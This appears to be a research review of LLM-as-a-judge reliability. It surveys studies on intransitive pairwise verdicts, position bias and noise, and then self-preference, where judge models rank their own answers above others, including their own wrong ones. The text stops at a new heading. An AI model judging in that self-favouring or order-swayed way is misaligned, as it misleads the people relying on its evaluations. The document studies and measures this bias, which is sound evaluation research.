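Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, measured strict cycles on 30 news articles from SummEval, each with eight machine-written summaries. Four judges chose the better of two summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance, with no ties allowed. Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest rate of cycles, 0.8% of triads, and Mistral-Small-3.1 had the highest, 4.1%, both when judging coherence. GPT-4o-mini's rate was between 1.3% and 2.6%, depending on the criterion. For sets of eight answers, rates of 0.8% and 4.1% correspond to coefficients of consistency of about 0.98 and 0.89.

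The share of articles with at least one cycle was much higher, between 33% and 67%. Gupta and Kumar conclude that inconsistency is widespread on particular articles despite the low averages. Part of the gap arises because each article has 56 triads. If 0.8% of triads were cycles, spread at random, about 36% of articles would contain at least one, compared with the 33% observed for Llama.

Mistral-Small fits their argument better. At a rate of 4.1%, a random spread would put a cycle in about 90% of articles, but only half of them had one. On its worst article, 17 of the 56 triads were cycles, more than the 14 expected from coin flips. (The calculation is rough, because triads share pairs and one odd verdict can create several cycles.)

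Position bias may have distorted these rates in either direction. The study used 40,320 pairwise judgments, exactly enough for each judge to compare each pair three times on each criterion, so the total can't include three more comparisons in the reverse order. If the summaries always appeared in the same sequence, a judge that always picked the first would produce a ranking with no cycles.

### AlpacaEval with and without ties

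Xu and colleagues used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They chose four trios of models by win rate on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. In the first trio, GPT-4o was far ahead of Qwen1.5-72B, which was far ahead of Mistral-7B. In the last, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and an early GPT-4 were nearly level. Each judge compared each pair twice in each order, at temperature 0.

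The table shows the percentage of prompts with intransitive verdicts. Xu and colleagues used the tie band for their main results. They also scored the same verdicts without it, so almost every pair had a winner.

| Gap between first and second model, second and third | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
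| Wide, wide | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Wide, narrow | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Narrow, wide | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Narrow, narrow | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With ties, GPT-3.5-Turbo has between two and six times as many intransitive cases as GPT-4-Turbo. Without ties, both judges have very few, and GPT-3.5-Turbo has fewer than GPT-4-Turbo in two of the four trios. The finding that the weaker judge is more intransitive therefore depends heavily on the tie band. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts changed with the order of the answers so often that most of its averaged win probabilities were close to one half. A narrow band turns these into ties, which are inconsistent with the remaining wins.

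Xu and colleagues defend the band by arguing that a tie indicates that the judge is uncertain. They can also cite the soft deviation, which uses no band and was about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in every trio and between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. However, their formula computes the divergence before averaging over repeated judgments, so position bias in single verdicts may raise the soft deviation too.

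For GPT-4-Turbo, both measures were highest when the three models being compared were nearly equal in quality. The violations largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged the judge's preferences over all the prompts, and none of the 1,140 possible trios of the 20 models formed a cycle.

### Larger sets and cyclic components

Wang and colleagues collected answers to 580 questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions from real users. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and ordinary order swapping, 15.22% of the sets of answers contained a violation. If a set of four contains a violation, one to four of its four triads are in violation, so a rate of 15.22% for sets of four corresponds to between 3.8% and 15.2% of triads. For sets of five, the lower limit is 1.5%. Most of the violations came from ties, and Wang and colleagues propose to repair the violations by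 breaking the ties.

The highest published figure comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that 67.96% of answers belonged to a cyclic component, with a structural entropy of 0.81. Their judge, Alibaba's large model Qwen2.5-Max, compared answers to AlpacaEval prompts in both orders. Each time, it wrote out its reasoning and then had to choose a winner.

The 68% figure means that the judge's verdicts could not put about two-thirds of the answers in a definite order. The other third had a clear place above or below each of the others, or shared one place in a consistent tie. The figure is not the share of verdicts that contradict one another. Yu and colleagues took their answers from 21 models, in one group of 14 and another of seven, and in groups of that size a single unstable pair can connect every answer. A judge that flipped a coin would score nearly 100%.

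### Newer judges, close answers and people

SAGE uses the most recent judges of these studies, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat, the version of GPT-5 used for ordinary conversation. Feng and colleagues tested 13 judge models on 650 questions, taken from an existing benchmark and from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has two sets of six answers, one easy to judge and one hard. The easy set comes from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with one billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers in the hard set, so most pairs are close in quality.

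Two checks support this division. In a sample of 50 questions, graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare an easy pair and 10.4 minutes to compare a hard one. When Feng and colleagues replaced the hard answers with answers from a large Qwen model, one judge's pair instability barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.386, so the difficulty is not specific to Gemini's writing.

They also tested 20 graduate students on a sample of 50 questions. The table shows results for the students and six of the judges. The last column is the total for the hard sets minus the changes that unstable pairs make unavoidable (15 times the pair instability).

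| Judge | Pair instability, easy | Pair instability, hard | Fewest changes, easy | Fewest changes, hard | Changes beyond the flips, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 5.18 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 7.87 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 4.43 | 7.69 | 0.73 |
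| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 | 0.27 |
| Graduate students | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 | 1.54 |

Every judge did much worse on the hard sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent, changed its verdict on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. Feng and colleagues say in their summary that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 fail on nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but in their results GPT-5-Chat changed its verdict on 44% of the hard pairs. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 50% of them, as often as if it had chosen at random. Llama-3.1-8B did so even more often, which is possible because position bias makes a judge contradict itself more often than chance would.

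The judges ran at their default temperatures, so these figures include noise as well as position bias. In ten repeated runs with a small Qwen model, the overall pair instability varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.0015.

The number of changes is meant to measure whether all the verdicts on a question fit together, but for judge models it adds little information beyond the flip rate. On the hard sets, unstable pairs alone account for at least 89% of the changes for each of the 13 judges, and 98% for GPT-5-Chat. The remaining changes are the only part of the score that cannot come from order effects or noise within single pairs. They somewhat understate the intransitivity, because an unstable pair can be settled in whichever direction fits the ranking.

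The students' pair instability was close to GPT-5-Chat's on the easy sets. On the hard sets, it was close to Qwen3-235B's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly more stable. The study did not test whether individual people are consistent, because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different students to prevent them from remembering their earlier choices. A changed verdict can therefore be a disagreement between two people, whereas both of a judge model's verdicts come from the same model.

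The same design may explain the last column, where the students' verdicts on the hard sets needed 1.54 changes beyond the flips, nearly twice the highest figure for any of the 13 models. If one student values brevity, another values detail and a third values tone, their verdicts on three different pairs can form a cycle even though each student is consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels are not a reliable gold standard. Their evidence supports this for labels pooled from several people, but much less for the judgments of one careful person.

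### Which figures can be compared

Strict-cycle rates are the easiest to compare across studies because they measure the same thing and share a chance level of 25%. Gupta and Kumar found rates of 0.8% to 4.1%, and Xu and colleagues found 0.25% to 2.86% when they scored their verdicts without ties. The comparison is inexact because only Xu and colleagues judged every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Still, average rates for six judges stayed below 5% of triads on two quite different tasks.

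Xu and colleagues' rates with ties, about 4% to 23%, are roughly comparable with the 1.5% to 15.2% of triads derived from Wang and colleagues' result. Both include violations that involve ties, but Wang and colleagues use a stricter rule that treats every changed verdict as a tie, which creates more opportunities for violations.

Yu and colleagues' 68% and Gupta and Kumar's 33% to 67% of articles are not comparable with any of these rates, because both figures grow with the number of answers per prompt even if the judge is no less consistent. They are useful only for comparing judges on answer sets of the same size.

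Pair instability in SAGE can be compared with the flip rates in the 2026 audit of 21 judges. GPT-4o-mini appears in both, and its rate ranges from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 50.2% on SAGE's hard pairs. The prompts and settings also differed, but a fourfold range for one model suggests that the choice of answers matters at least as much as the choice of judge. A new judge's flip rate or cycle rate is hard to interpret without results for an older judge on the same answers.

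The strict-cycle rates were all measured on models from 2023 to early 2025. SAGE tested newer models but does not report strict cycles separately, so these studies do not show how often the judges of 2026 form them.

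## Why the verdicts are intransitive

A judge can give intransitive verdicts because it is influenced by the order in which it sees the answers, cannot detect small differences in quality, gives noisy verdicts, or ranks answers by more than one standard. These causes can act together. They differ in whether one score per answer could still describe the judge's preferences.

### Order effects

Position bias alone can produce a cycle of verdicts. Suppose answers A, B and C are equally good and the judge always picks the one it sees first. If it sees the pairs as (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the last pair appears as (A, C) instead, A beats C and the verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C.

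Order swapping turns all three verdicts into ties, which removes this cycle, but a weaker position bias can still cause violations. For example, a judge without noise might score answers A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 and have a position bias b of 1.5. Neighbouring answers are only 1 point apart, so their verdicts flip when the order is swapped and count as ties. A and C are 2 points apart, so A wins in both orders even though both answers tie with B, which is an indifference violation.

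Xu and colleagues measured how much answer order contributes to intransitivity by dividing the 805 AlpacaEval prompts into two groups. On order-consistent prompts, the judge picked the same answer in both orders for all three pairs. On order-affected prompts, its pick changed with the order for at least one pair. The table shows the results for GPT-4-Turbo and three models of nearly equal quality.

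| Prompts | Number | Intransitive, with ties | Intransitive, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-consistent | 217 | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Order-affected | 588 | 67 (11.4%) | 22 (3.7%) |

Xu and colleagues also tried five other versions of the judge's prompt. Across all six versions, with ties, 777 of the 799 intransitive cases (97%) were on order-affected prompts.

Xu and colleagues then replaced order swapping with a random order for each pair. GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations increased, and they report that swapping reduced violations by 17% to 44%, depending on the trio of models. The answers and the judge stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that order matters. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, where order affected over 96% of prompts, swapping slightly increased violations because it produced so many ties.

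Violations also became more common as the position difference increased. The position difference is the change in an answer's win probability when the two answers in a pair swap places, summed over the three pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 3. This correlation is weaker evidence than the random-order experiment, because similarity in answer quality could cause both the larger position difference and the violations. Position easily sways verdicts between answers of similar quality, and such answers are also the most likely to form cycles for other reasons.

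Position bias explains ties better than it explains strict cycles. If the bias is equally strong in both orders, averaging the two orders prevents it from causing cycles, even when its strength varies between pairs. The 22 order-affected cases without ties therefore need a further cause. The two orders may nearly cancel out on some pairs, leaving a tiny difference that decides the winner almost at random.

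Results with written reasoning fit this account. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, the number of order-consistent prompts rose from 217 to 301, but intransitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153 with ties and from 23 to 47 without. Once a judge has written an argument for one answer, it probably assigns that answer a probability near one. If it then argues for the other answer after the swap, the average is very close to one half.

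Some prompts get intransitive verdicts even though the judge's verdicts stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped, which suggests that order effects are not the only cause. Xu and colleagues conclude from such cases that the judge's own criteria can produce cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, when answers are close. With the standard judge prompt, this conclusion rests on one case in 217. The other versions of the judge prompt produced between 0 and 10 such cases each. The version with the most gave the judge a checklist, had it write out its reasoning and allowed it to declare a tie.

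### A threshold of discrimination

A judge may fail to detect small differences in quality. Suppose answers A, B and C have qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge cannot detect a gap of 1 or less. It ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. A single scale of quality and a fixed threshold are enough to produce this indifference violation. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described such preferences in 1956 and called them semiorders.

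A threshold can produce only some kinds of violation. If A beats B and B beats C, each gap exceeds the threshold, so the gap between A and C is more than twice the threshold and A must beat C. This rules out cycles, in which C beats A, and mixed cases, in which A and C tie. Of the 14 intransitive patterns for three answers, a threshold allows only the six indifference violations. Four answers allow a stricter test. If A beats B and B beats C, no fourth answer can tie with both A and C, because it would have to be within one threshold of each.

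Wang and colleagues divide violations the same way. Their "inequality" class contains the indifference violations, and their "circular" class contains the cycles and mixed cases. Most of the violations they found are in the inequality class, which is consistent with a threshold but also with chance. For a coin-flipping judge, 63% of the violations after order swapping are indifference violations. For a judge with as many ties as the coin-flipping one, only a share well above 63% would favour a threshold over random verdicts.

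The results of Xu and colleagues also give a minimum share for violations that involve ties. A strict cycle found with the tie band remains a cycle without it, so there can be no more strict cycles with the band than without it. Across the four trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo had about 180 intransitive cases with the band and 43 without, so at least 76% of the 180 involve a tie. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, at least 94% do. These shares include mixed cases, which a threshold cannot produce.

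Position bias can cause an indifference violation even when the judge notices every difference between the answers. After strict order swapping, the verdicts of a noiseless judge with a constant position bias b also form a semiorder, with b as the threshold. To tell position bias from a discrimination threshold, one can let the judge declare ties and look at each order separately. When the difference is below the threshold, a judge with a discrimination threshold declares a tie in both orders, whereas a judge with a position bias names a different winner in each. Wang and colleagues record both results as ties, so their totals do not distinguish between them.

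### Random noise around one ranking

Most methods for combining verdicts assume that the judge has one ranking and sometimes departs from it by chance. Some methods for preparing training data also remove cyclic verdicts as noise. Coin flips would produce cycles 25% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate falls to about 13% when neighbouring answers are one point apart, 3% at two points and 0.4% at three. Noise could therefore produce the strict-cycle rates of 0.25% to 4.1% in the previous section.

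Repeating the comparisons tests whether Bradley–Terry noise explains the cycles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is as likely as the reverse cycle, however much the answers' scores differ, because the score differences around any loop add up to zero. If the same cycle appears in most repetitions, this noise is not the cause.

Noise can include errors that a judge repeats every time it compares the same pair. Rerunning the comparison does not remove such errors, but averaging over many prompts does, provided the errors on different prompts are unrelated. This may be why Xu and colleagues, who ran their judges at temperature 0, where repeated verdicts vary little, still found violations of transitivity but found no cycles among the models after averaging over all the prompts.

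Chawla and colleagues tested the noise explanation on seven open models with between 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models chose between items on four tasks:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, from the Moral Machine collection of dilemmas
- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt, and had to choose one item each time.

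The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which holds whenever each item has one score and the noise is independent and equally strong for all items. Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by Borda score. For every three items, they measured how far the top item's win rate over the bottom one fell short of the larger of two other win rates, top over middle and middle over bottom, and averaged these shortfalls. They then fitted a curve in which a larger Borda gap never lowers the higher-scoring item's chance of winning. From this curve they simulated 1,000 data sets with the same number of comparisons to see how large a shortfall noise alone would produce.

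The observed shortfall was larger in nearly all cases. To rule out prompt wording and order as causes, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each combination of the two, and the excess remained significant in every one. The median excess ranged from a negligible 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Some violations were true cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

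But keeping the order fixed does not remove position bias. Suppose a model scores items A, B and C at 0, 0.7 and 1.4, always sees the lower-scored item of each pair first, and adds 1 to the score of whichever item comes first. A then beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, even though the model has only one underlying score per item. The main test avoids this by using both orders equally, but it pools the four wordings. A test that balanced the orders within each wording would deal with both problems.

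In the city task, the cities were listed from largest to smallest, so in one of the two orders a constant bias toward one position reinforces the correct ranking. The excess appeared in that order too, so position bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation for models that know the cities well.

The test also can't rule out noise that differs between pairs. A model might compare A with B and B with C reliably, but A with C less reliably because they differ in many ways at once. A's win rate over C could then fall below its win rate over B, which violates the strong condition even if the verdicts still fit the ranking A, B, C.

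### Several orderings in one judge

Consistent rankings can combine into an inconsistent one. Suppose three criteria rank three answers as follows:

- accuracy: A, B, C
- clarity: B, C, A
- brevity: C, A, B.

Suppose answer A beats answer B on accuracy and brevity, B beats answer C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A judge that picks whichever answer wins on more criteria will produce a cycle every time, even without noise or position bias. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May applied it to the choices of a single person, with criteria in place of voters.

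A judge might also switch between orderings from one comparison to the next. Two orderings can be enough to produce a cycle if the judge is more decisive under one than the other. Suppose a judge scores A, B and C at 6, 3 and 0 in 40% of comparisons and at 0, 1 and 2 in the other 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A beats B 54% of the time, B beats C 54% of the time, and C beats A 53% of the time, so repeating the comparisons won't remove the cycle.

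Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data. For each comparison, the model draws one of up to five components according to their weights. Each component has its own set of scores and its own probability of deciding by coin flip instead of by the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers summarise the weights as an effective number of components, the exponential of the weights' entropy, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. For human participants' votes on the moral dilemmas, the fitted weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57.

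The table shows the effective number of components for each language model. An asterisk marks a fit that Chawla and colleagues flag as poorly converged, meaning the fitting procedure did not reach a reliable result.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
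| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Different components can reflect factual errors rather than different values. Several models had more than one component on questions about population and half-life, which have correct answers. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components with a combined weight of 41% ranked Denver third among the 50 cities, while the main component ranked it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues call this kind of persistent error about particular items structured confusion.

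The evidence that several orderings cause the violations is mixed. Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture model's predictions by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. The gains on jokes and cities were small or absent, although most of the models had more than one component there.

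Eight of the 28 fits found a single component even though the transitivity test detected excess violations in the same data. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess was 0.077, one of the largest in the study. A single component satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must have caused the violations in these eight cases.

The highest counts are also uncertain. The statistical model allows at most five components, and in trials on simulated data it recovered five less reliably than four. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate several orderings from noise correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent confirmation that the components are real. Because the fit pools all wordings and both presentation orders, a component could also reflect the prompt. The language models chose between jokes, people, cities and isotopes rather than grading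 chatbot answers, so the counts do not carry over directly to judge models.

Experiments with language-model judges give less support to the idea that mixed criteria cause intransitivity. If mixed criteria caused most violations, judging one criterion at a time should remove them. Wang and colleagues asked three judges to compare answers to 120 questions separately for factual accuracy, coherence and helpfulness. With ordinary order swapping, between 17% and 20% of triads still violated transitivity. Gupta and Kumar's judges also assessed one criterion at a time and still produced strict cycles.

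Feng and colleagues propose a related cause, which they call situational preference. A judge may change its criteria depending on which two answers it compares, even though the question is the same. It might prefer A to B for style, B to C for accuracy and C to A for brevity. To test this, they had the judge write one set of criteria per question and apply it to every pair. The flip rate fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed to reach a ranking fell by 11.0%.

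These results show that fixed criteria help, but they don't show that shifting criteria cause intransitivity. Criteria that depend only on the pair would stay the same when its two answers swap places, so they would not cause flips. Yet flips fell more than the total number of changes. On the hard sets, flips made up at least 89% of that total for every judge in the main test. If the same held here, the drop in flips alone should have reduced the total by at least 14%. The total fell by only 11.0%, which suggests that contradictions between different pairs did not decrease and may have increased.

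Xu and colleagues obtained a weaker result with a similar method. They gave GPT-4-Turbo a fixed checklist of yes-or-no questions for each prompt. Intransitive cases fell from 68 to 64 with ties and stayed at 23 without them.

### When one utility can be recovered

A constant position bias leaves a single utility recoverable, because one can estimate the lean and subtract it.

Verdicts from a judge with a discrimination threshold are also consistent with a single utility, but they give less detail about it. In the example with qualities of 2, 1 and 0, counting each tie as half a win gives A, B and C average win rates of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, which is the correct order despite the intransitive verdicts. The distances between the qualities remain uncertain, since qualities of 1.5, 1 and 0 would produce the same verdicts.

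Independent noise is the easiest to handle, because with enough repetitions one can recover both the order of the answers and the distances between them from the win rates. If some pairs are noisier than others, the order is still recoverable, but Bradley–Terry scores misstate the distances. Errors that recur on every run require more prompts or more answers, because repeating the same comparison repeats the error.

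When a judge uses several orderings, there is generally no single utility that reproduces its verdicts. In the example with two orderings, the Borda scores of A, B and C are about 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The answers look nearly equal by these scores, although each ordering separates them clearly and the two orderings put different answers first. An accurate description of the judge needs both sets of scores and the share of comparisons in which the judge uses each.

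## Self-preference: judges that favour their own text

A judge whose verdicts fit a single ranking can still rank its own answers too high. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may be better than the others.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models each answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but this is weak evidence of bias because the other seven judges also ranked its answers best on average. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, whose answers were the weakest of the eight, ranked them above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but that was still slightly higher than the other judges placed them.

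To separate self-preference from quality, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. They have used human votes, other judge models and tasks with checkable answers.

### Controls for quality

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared eight early judges with the votes of people on Chatbot Arena. The bias score is how often a judge agreed with people when they preferred its own answer, minus how often it agreed when they preferred the other model's. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight, 0.52, because it agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second.

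Mistakes in human votes inflate a strong model's bias score. Suppose a model's answer is truly better on 900 of 1,000 pairs and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. (Two such people would agree on 82% of pairs, about the rate that Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench.) The model then loses 180 votes, and half of those are mistakes. A judge that always picks the better answer would agree with 50% of the votes against the model and 99% of the votes for it. Its bias score would be 0.49, although it has no bias. For a model whose answers are truly worse on 900 pairs, the same calculation gives −0.49. This may partly explain why GPT-4 scored highest and three early open models scored below zero.

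Other judge models can replace the human voters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the judge's scores for its own answers and subtracts the scores that outside models support. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark the answers of 20 other models out of ten, and counts two answers as equal if their marks are within 0.25 points of each other. It then measures how often each model picks its own answer from an equal pair, compared with a baseline from pairs that do not include its answers. It reports that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased.

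The outside models have their own preferences and errors, which weakens this method. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when they marked the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Some pairs called equal may therefore differ in quality.

In mathematics and programming, a program can check which answer is correct. This avoids disputes about quality, but it only works for tasks with a right answer. Even then, a judge that picks its own wrong answer may have missed the mistake rather than favoured its own text.

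### Early explanations: recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from two collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of human writers, choosing the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another.

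For every pair of models, the win probabilities they gave their own summaries added up to more than one. If two judges agree about quality, the sum is exactly one, because when the first gives its own summary a probability of p, the second gives its own 1 − p. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly in line with it. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or the number of vowels, showed the same relationship between accuracy and self-preference. The researchers also ruled out better writing after training as the explanation, because judges on average slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

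The experiment links recognition to preference, but as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that one causes the other. Another possible explanation is that a model trained to name its own summary kept doing so when asked about quality, because the training and test pairs looked the same and differed only in the question.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed instead that a judge favours familiar text, meaning text that resembles its own, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the models,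 the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. They could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the highest bias score, because they had no perplexity values for it.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to measure how much self-preference is justified. Eleven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The questions came from MATH500 (mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (programming).

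Models that solved more of the problems also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. Much of this preference was legitimate. Chen and colleagues looked at the pairs where exactly one answer was correct and counted how often a judge was right when it picked its own. On MATH500 this share was 96.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95.2% for the largest Llama model, and on the other two tests it was between 81% and 89% for these models.

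Judges did much worse when their own answer was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 86% of such pairs on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often than weaker models did.

The 96.6% and the 86% are compatible because their denominators differ. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B is the correct model on 96 of 100 pairs and picks its own answer on all 96. On the other four pairs it picks its own answer 86% of the time, or 3.4 times on average. When it picks its own answer, it is then correct 96.6% of the time. A judge that picked its own answer on all 100 pairs would still reach 96%. A high legitimate share therefore shows that the model is good at the task, but is little evidence of whether it judges fairly.

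Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether the mistakes come from self-preference or from an inability to judge hard questions. They first measured the probability that a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse than a reference answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference, and measured again. The difference between the two probabilities shows how much the judge's vote depends on having written the answer.

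Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was zero or negative. The table shows results for eight of the judges on MMLU.

| Judge | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over the control, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 10.3 |
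| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.8% | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |

Judges differ widely around this average. A result below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so it offsets the results of judges that keep much of their bias. On MMLU, about a third of the original figure remains for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The excess also grows with model size, which supports the trend Chen and colleagues found. The estimates for the largest models are less certain because those models gave few wrong answers (50 for Qwen2.5-72B).

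Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the test on the news collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less probability than they gave other models' worse summaries. These results weaken the evidence that the original models favoured their own summaries, but don't address the effect of training a model to recognise its own text.

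The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. Restricting the replacements to answers with the same mistake gave similar results, though with more uncertainty.

Findings also differ on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and least often when the judges were models trained to reason at length. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and tended to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

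### The same answer, ranked by different judges

The medical test by Ansari and colleagues uses the newest judges. It controls for quality by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the other seven judges and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. A positive result means that the model ranked its own answer closer to first than the others did on average. The judges did not know who had written the answers, which appeared in random order.

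All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The table gives the published bias figures, which are also adjusted for presentation order. The average places are derived from the published win rates and mean ranks.

| Judge | Own answers ranked above competing ones | Average place from own model | Average place from the other seven | Bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
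| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The table may understate how much Claude Opus 5 favours its own answers. The other judges already put those answers in second place on average, and no answer can place higher than first, so the largest bias it could show is about 1.0.

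GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of five) than the other judges did, but it still ranked them above nearly all the other answers. It probably marks every answer strictly. Comparing ranks instead of raw scores separates self-preference from this strictness.

The bias was about the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked 100 of the questions without a list of criteria. It was smaller in 200 simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

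Ansari and colleagues have not finished collecting doctors' reviews of the answers, so it is unclear which judges are closer to expert opinion. A model may also write answers that meet the same standards it applies as a judge. It would then rank them highly even without a bias towards its own text, and the other judges would disagree because they apply different standards.

### Favour towards the judge's own family

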